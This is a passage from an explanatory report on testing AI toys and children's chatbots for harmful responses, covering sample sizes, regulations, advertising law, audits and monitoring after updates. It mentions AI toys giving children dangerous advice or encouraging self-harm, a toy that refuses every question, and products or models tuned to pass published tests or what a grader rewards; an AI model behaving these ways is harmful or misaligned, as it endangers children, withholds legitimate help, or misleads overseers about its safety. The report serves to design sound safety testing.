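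A tolerance of 20 percent is less dangerous than it sounds for poisons, because a child who opens a package has not yet swallowed anything and because parents can also keep medicine out of reach, which makes the package a second barrier. According to a consent form in the regulation, child-resistant packages have prevented thousands of poisonings since 1970, and their use on prescription medicines may have saved more than 350 children's lives since 1974.

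For packages that hold pills separately, a child counts as a failure if he or she gets at enough pills to seriously harm a 25-pound child, or at more than eight, whichever number is lower. For example, if two pills could cause serious harm, a child who gets at two counts as a failure.

An AI toy shouldn't get the same 20 percent tolerance, because a harmful response reaches the child directly. The method is still a useful model because testers count children rather than attempts, and the rule specifies in advance when they may add another group.

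Child-resistant packages are also tested with adults, so that manufacturers don't make packages nobody can open. In a panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90 percent must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. An AI toy needs a similar check, because a toy that refused every question could pass a test for harmful content and still be useless to a child who needs help.

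AI product tests can't use real children as readily as package tests do. Opening a package under supervision doesn't hurt a child, but hearing encouragement to self-harm might, so tests for grave harms need simulated children.

### Three injuries among 2.4 million play sets

In November 2006, Mattel recalled about 2.4 million Polly Pocket play sets in the United States because small magnets could fall out. According to the recall notice, there had been 170 reports of loose magnets, and three children had been seriously injured after swallowing more than one. Magnets can attract each other through the bowel walls, and all three children needed surgery for perforated intestines.

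That is one known serious injury for every 800,000 sets. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such injury before launch, Mattel would have needed to give families about 2.4 million sets, as many as it later recalled. The true injury rate may have been higher, since not everyone reports an injury, but no realistic trial could have measured it.

Reports of loose magnets were more common, at one for every 14,000 sets. A trial would have needed about 42,000 families to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one report, still far more than a toy maker could be expected to recruit.

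Testers can look for the cause of the injury instead. ASTM F963 limits the strength of any magnet that fits in the small-parts cylinder and is either loose when the toy arrives or comes off during the use-and-abuse tests. A magnet's strength depends largely on the toy's design, so a laboratory can find a dangerous magnet by testing a few toys.

AI testers can take a similar approach by counting instances of dangerous advice rather than injuries. An AI toy may tell many children where to find knives before one of them is hurt, so the advice is easier to detect than the injury. But testers have to know which responses are dangerous, just as toy regulators had to learn that swallowing two small magnets is more dangerous than swallowing one.

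### What current rules require of AI toys

The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation, 2025/2509, came into force in January 2026 and applies to toys from August 2030. It requires manufacturers to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. It sets no minimum number of test conversations or maximum harm rate. European standards for the regulation could add such figures before 2030.

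California will ban toys with companion chatbots from January 2027 instead of testing them. The law, quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, forbids anyone to make or sell them, and it expires on 1 January 2031. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) describes a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like, adaptive responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The bill's author presents the ban as a four-year moratorium on such toys for children under 16, according to the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*.

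New York followed in November 2026 with a five-year ban. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect 90 days after the governor signed it and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

Amazon now requires advance approval for AI toys, as it does for fire extinguishers and life jackets, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). The toys must have content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete a child's data. The requirements TechSpot lists do not include a test size or harm rate.

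| Rule | Main requirement | Minimum test size | Maximum harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Safety assessment before sale | None | None |
| California's SB 867 | No sales until 2031 | None, because no test result lifts the ban | None |
| New York's ban | No sales for five years | None, because no test result lifts the ban | None |
| Amazon's approval rule | Approval, filters and parental controls | None reported | None reported |
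| US child-resistant packaging rule | Test with a panel of children | 50 to 200 children | 15% of children in 5 minutes, 20% in 10 |

Amazon can check one toy to confirm that it has a content filter, but it needs a sample of conversations to learn how often the filter fails. Depending on the product, sellers in Amazon's screened categories can qualify with third-party tests, ongoing tests or extra liability insurance. If insurance alone were enough for an AI toy, approval would provide no evidence about the toy's responses, although an insurer might demand tests before offering cover.

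The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that California's ban applies whatever safety measures a manufacturer takes. Even a toy bear with a record of a million harmless conversations would be illegal. This weakens the incentive to gather evidence, at least for companies that sell mainly in California. But no regulator has yet decided how much evidence would be enough, and Children Now argues that a pause gives the state time to modernise its rules. The pause will achieve little if the ban expires in 2031 before anyone has written a test.

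### The case for a fixed test and the risk of tuning

With a fixed test, every manufacturer would know what it has to achieve, and no company could submit ten easy conversations as proof of safety. A fixed test could also avoid duplicate work. One commenter told CPSC that some retailers made manufacturers send the same product to as many as four laboratories. If retailers agreed on a single test for AI toys, they could all accept the same report.

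CPSC's reasons for refusing to set a sample size are weaker for AI toys. The agency regulates products as different as cribs and crayons, but AI toys all hold conversations, so a common method could cover most of them. Simulating 3,000 conversations would also cost small companies less than destroying 3,000 toys, although they would still have to pay people to check the grading.

The most serious objection is that companies would tune their products to pass. Suppose a toy maker trains its model on 500 published test prompts until the toy passes all of them, but it still fails on 5 percent of new prompts of the same kind. A test with only 59 new prompts would show at least one failure 95 percent of the time.

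The packaging test avoids this problem even though its instructions have been public since 1995. Manufacturers know the children's ages, the time limits and the tester's exact words, and they can design a cap to pass. But each test uses new children, and if they can't open the cap, other children of that age probably can't either. Designing a package to pass the test therefore mostly means making it harder for children to open.

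A test for AI toys could work the same way. The regulator would publish the definition of harm, the age ranges, the number of conversations and the pass limits. An independent laboratory would write new conversations for every test. The laboratory should buy the toys from ordinary shops and test them with the settings customers get, so that a company can't submit a specially prepared version.

New prompts don't fully solve the problem. If every laboratory writes the same kind of short, polite conversation, companies will learn to handle that kind and may neglect conversations that are long or involve a distressed child. The regulator would need to revise the mix of conversations regularly, using evidence from real use. Even so, a fixed procedure with fresh conversations seems much better than letting each retailer decide what "safe" means.

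## Wording the claim, checking it and renewing it

US law requires a company to have evidence for a safety claim before advertising it. But neither advertising law nor California's new law on children's chatbots specifies how many test conversations are enough. The company has to choose that number, then word its claim to match what the test supports.

### What advertising law requires

A policy statement by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it, including claims an advertisement only implies. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if the tests support the claim, although the FTC may then decide not to take action.

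How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of the evidence, and how much experts consider reasonable. For a children's chatbot, most of these factors favour a large test, because a false claim could put a child in danger and simulating more conversations costs little.

A company's wording can also raise the requirement. If it advertises that "tests prove" something, it must have tests that prove it. The FTC also advises advertisers that safety claims usually need scientific evidence evaluated by qualified people, and that praise from satisfied customers isn't enough. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, recommends tests tailored to the specific claim, with results statistically significant at the 95 percent level. For a claim that harm is rare,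 this means ruling out harm rates above the advertised limit. A test of 1,000 conversations without harm can't do that for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The FTC judges advertisements aimed at children from a child's point of view and warns that fine print can't correct a misleading headline. If a box promises "a friend who always keeps you safe", a seven-year-old may take it literally, and a footnote about confidence bounds wouldn't help. In the same advice, the FTC tells companies with online catalogues to ask manufacturers for evidence instead of repeating their claims, so a retailer has its own reason to request the test report.

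### NGL Labs and the cases against OpenAI

In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney took action against NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app. According to the FTC, NGL marketed the app as a "safe space for teens" and claimed that its "world class AI content moderation" filtered out bullying. The complaint alleged that this claim was false and that NGL knew young users were being harassed. NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The settlement also forbids them from misrepresenting what any AI technology can do.

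The FTC's guidance for other companies treats claims about AI as objective statements that need proof, not as harmless boasting. But the NGL case doesn't show how much proof is enough. A news outlet had found that NGL's filter let through messages such as "You're fat" and "Everyone hates you". When a filter misses insults that common, a handful of messages can discredit it. If a chatbot caused harm in 1 in 5,000 conversations and its maker advertised 1 in 10,000, it would be much harder to show that the claim was false.

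The FTC later ordered Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, to stop making unsubstantiated claims about the tool's accuracy. Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) approves of that order, though it criticizes the agency's newer plans for chatbots as overreach.

In 2026, several states challenged OpenAI's safety claims. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a press release from Florida's attorney general, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The complaint opens with a screenshot of the phrase "Built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's parental control policy, according to News From The States. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, reports that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT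 as safe.

By October, at least eight states were suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege, among other things, that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Many of the allegations may predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC has also confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but that news reports did not describe the conduct under investigation.

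These cases may force courts to decide what "adequate" testing means. "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, so no number of conversations could disprove it. But a parent could reasonably take it to mean that the product is safe for a child, and the FTC expects companies to have evidence for reasonable interpretations of their advertisements. A vague claim may therefore be riskier for a company than a precise, numerical one.

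### What Adam's Law leaves open

California's SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if nobody designed them for companionship. A homework app that remembers earlier chats and comforts an upset child could qualify.

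Before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, it must write a risk assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the assessment to summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each type of harm and describe the methods in general terms. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests.

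The law sets no sample size, maximum harm rate or confidence level. The June version came closer to requiring a measured rate. It called for companies to assess how likely each harm was, using data from actual use, and for the state's attorney general to write regulations for audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text has none of these requirements. It requires "representative samples" of children and parents only to check every two years that they can find and use the safety controls, not to test what the chatbot tells children.

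Each chatbot needs an independent audit by January 2029 or before its first release, whichever is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of homework apps, are exempt until 2032. Auditors check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and they describe how it tested its safeguards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company complied with the law without saying whether it tested enough conversations.

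Adam's Law can still help a company design its test. It lists 14 behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious and discouraging a child from taking breaks. The list is a good starting point for a written definition of harm. The law also limits a child's session to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, so the test should include hour-long conversations.

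### A homework app with 200,000 users

Suppose a homework app has 200,000 users aged 10 to 12, who each have three conversations a week with it. The company wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain a harmful response. An AI grader will check the conversations, and people will review everything it flags. The company will need no confirmed harm in this many conversations:

| Step | Conversations needed |
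|---|---|
| Independent conversations and a perfect grader | 29,956 |
| The grader catches only 90 percent of harms | about 33,300 |
| Conversations with the same child resemble each other (design effect of 1.5) | about 50,000 |

The company invites randomly chosen families until 8,334 agree to let it read two weeks of conversations. At six conversations per child, that makes 50,004. If the correlation between one child's conversations is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5.

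The total of 50,000 is approximate. The beta-binomial model, which handles clustering more exactly than a design effect, would require only about 40,800 conversations. But the company has treated the grader's 90 percent sensitivity as certain. If that figure comes from a trial in which the grader caught 180 of 200 known harms, the true sensitivity could be as low as 85 percent. Allowing for this raises the beta-binomial requirement to about 52,600. The two approximations nearly cancel out, but a company that had only those 200 examples should test the extra 2,600 or so conversations.

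Suppose the company has better evidence for the 90 percent, tests 50,004 conversations and confirms none as harmful. It has met its target. But the children have 600,000 conversations a week, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 60 harmful conversations a week, or 2,160 in a 36-week school year. The true number may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

The company also took a considerable risk of failing the test. Even if the app's true rate were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, the test would find at least one harmful conversation about a third of the time. If it found exactly one, the upper bound would be about 1 in 6,300. The company could publish that figure in place of the original claim, which the test would no longer support.

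### One supported claim and two overstatements

| Wording | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| "We checked 50,004 conversations that 8,334 children aged 10 to 12 had with version 4 in October 2026, and confirmed no harmful responses. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 conversations." | Yes, with 95 percent confidence, if the company publishes its definition of harm and explains that only consenting families took part |
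| "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 children will ever get a harmful response." | No. A child has 108 conversations in a school year, so the limit allows harm to as many as 1 child in 93 each year |
| "Tests prove that our app is safe for children." | No. The test covered one age group, one version and the harms in the company's definition, and it didn't measure effects on the children |

The second claim keeps the same number and changes only the unit. For a claim about children, the company can instead use the fact that none of the 8,334 children had a confirmed harmful conversation. With an allowance for the grader's misses, this result supports an upper limit of about 1 in 2,500 children having a harmful conversation over two weeks.

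The supported claim has two sentences because the first would mislead without the second. Many parents would take "no harmful responses in 50,004 conversations" to mean that the product never gives harmful responses. An advertisement should therefore print both sentences in the same type size.

Even the supported claim combines all types of harm. The company needs a separate claim about encouragement to self-harm, and a separate test of conversations in which children bring up self-harm.

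### What to publish with the claim

Kaur's template for reporting a test that found no harm has 22 fields, and testers complete it once for each type of harm and each model. A parent or retailer could judge the homework app's claim from a shorter list:

| Item | Homework app |
|---|---|
| Product, version and dates | Version 4, two weeks in October 2026 |
| Definition of harm | Published before the test |
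| Source of the conversations | Children aged 10 to 12 whose parents agreed |
| Unit and exact number tested | 50,004 conversations |
| Exact number harmful, in the same unit | 0 |
| Number of children and conversations per child | 8,334 children, six each |
| Correlation within each child, or an upper limit on it | At most 0.1, from an earlier version |
| Grader's sensitivity and how the company measured it | 90 percent, from known harmful examples |
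| Upper bound from the raw counts | 1 in 16,700 |
| Upper bound after corrections for clustering and missed harms | 1 in 12,300, from the beta-binomial model |
| Harms too rare for this test to rule out | Encouragement to self-harm, with a description of the other evidence |

A company is most likely to leave out the last item. If a harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the company to admit that finding no cases doesn't rule it out, and to name the evidence it relies on instead. For the homework app, that evidence might include tests with simulated children in distress and a record of how the company handled real cases.

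The company should also publish how app use differs between the families who agreed and those who refused. A reader can't judge from the 50,004 conversations alone whether they represent the other 191,666 children.

An auditor can learn more by asking for records than by recalculating the bound. These questions each have an answer that should worry the auditor:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
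| When did you fix the definition of harm, the sample size and the pass mark? | The date is later than the first results |
| How many times did you run this test, including runs that failed? | There is one report but several revisions of the product |
| Which conversations did you exclude, and when? | Someone removed long or unfinished conversations after grading |
| How many different children or scripts produced the sample? | Thousands of conversations came from a few dozen scripts |
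| Which known harms did the grader miss? | The company knows how often graders agreed but not what they missed |
| Who decided that a flagged response was acceptable? | The product team overruled the reviewers, with no written reasons |
| Did customers have the same version and settings? | The tested app had a stricter filter or different instructions |
| What has changed since the test? | Nobody kept a list of updates |

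An auditor should also reread a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If the auditor read 299 and found no harm, they could rule out a harm rate above 1 percent in that group. That limit is a hundred times higher than the one the company claims, but the sample would reveal a grader that had failed badly or a definition that left out obvious harms.

### How far an update can move the results

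The upper bound applies only to version 4. If the company changes the model, the standing instructions or the filters, the harm rate may change too, and the old test can't show by how much.

One update to GPT-5 cut its measured failure rate about ninefold, from 73 to 8 percent, on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI compared the two versions in October 2025, using an automated grader to judge whether they complied with the company's desired behaviour. Compliance rose from 27 percent for the August version to 92 percent for the new one. On similar sets, it rose from 50 to 97 percent for emotional reliance and from 77 to 91 percent for self-harm and suicide.

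These scores probably exaggerate the improvement users saw. OpenAI estimated that the same update reduced poor responses to difficult mental health conversations in actual traffic by 65 percent, or about threefold. It also used its written guides to good and bad responses to teach the model and track its performance, so the new version may have learned what the grader rewards. The conversations also weren't specific to children.

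This update made the model safer, but an update can also make a model less safe. If the homework app's harm rate were at its limit and an update increased it ninefold, the children would have 540 harmful conversations a week instead of 60, while the app was still advertised as having fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before a company releases any update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. But a company can't know whether an update has changed performance until it tests the new version. A sensible policy would be to run a short test of every update before children get it, except for cosmetic changes such as a button's colour, and a full test if the short one shows a difference. The policy would also cover updates made by the developer of the underlying model.

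### When older data can count

Testing 50,000 new conversations after every update would be slow, so the company will want to reuse its old results. It can pool them with new results at full weight only if the update could not have affected the responses, and if the definition of harm, the grading and the mix of children are the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change.

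For other updates, the company can count the old data at a discount. Suppose it has good evidence that the new version's harm rate is at most k times the old one's. If both tests find no harm, the upper bound for the new version is about

3 / (new conversations + old conversations / k)

where both numbers are effective sample sizes, after corrections for missed harms and clustering. This works because a harm rate of p in the new version implies a rate of at least p/k in the old one, which makes the old clean result less likely too. With k at 2, the old test counts for half, and the company needs about 25,000 new conversations instead of 50,000. The discount compounds with each update, so after three such updates the original test would count for only an eighth.

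The company can estimate k by giving both versions the same hard prompts, on which failures are common. If both versions fail 10 percent of the time, about 230 prompts would give the company an 80 percent chance of showing that the new version is no more than twice as bad. But this assumes that rare harms change by the same factor as failures on hard prompts. The GPT-5 update changed failures ninefold on one measure and threefold on another, so k should be well above the ratio the company observes. For grave harms, the company should start again with new data.

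### Watching for a change without false alarms

After launch, the company should keep grading a random sample of conversations, because children may start using the app differently even if the app stays the same. If it grades 5,000 a week and the harm rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it would find one harmful conversation every two weeks on average.

If a company raises an alarm after any week with three or more harmful conversations, and the rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 53 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The chance in any one week is only 1.4 percent, but the company applies the rule 52 times a year. After a few false alarms, the staff may begin to ignore alarms.

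The betting method that lets a company stop a test early also works for monitoring, with the bet reversed. A hypothetical bettor starts with $1 and bets that the harm rate has risen to 1 in 2,000. Each harmful conversation multiplies the money by five, and each clean one reduces it by 0.04 percent. The company raises the alarm if the money reaches $20, because the chance of that ever happening is again at most 5 percent when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower.

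A long run of clean weeks would leave the bettor with almost no money and slow to react when something went wrong. The company can solve this by dividing the dollar into 52 equal stakes and starting a new bet with one of them each week. It raises the alarm when all the money together reaches $20. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5 percent, and the fresh stake each week lets the company respond to a recent change.

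The drawback is a slower alarm. If an update raised the harm rate to 1 in 2,000, children would have 300 harmful conversations a week. With 5,000 conversations graded a week and a grader that misses a tenth of harms, the alarm would take about five weeks on average, and children would have about 1,400 harmful conversations in that time. Grading 20,000 a week would shorten the delay to a little over a week. The company should decide how many harmful conversations it could tolerate before an alarm and set the amount of grading accordingly.

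Grave harms need a simpler rule. One confirmed encouragement to self-harm should start an investigation the same day, whatever the bettor's balance.

The company can use the same weekly sample to renew the claim. Few of the 5,000 conversations will come from the same child, so clustering has little effect and the company needs only about 33,300 conversations without harm. If it commits in advance to seven weeks of grading and confirms no harm, it can claim a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the new version. Until then, it can't justify advertising that limit for the new version unless discounted older data make up the shortfall. An app that changes every month would never complete the seven weeks, so its maker would have to grade more conversations each week or release fewer updates.
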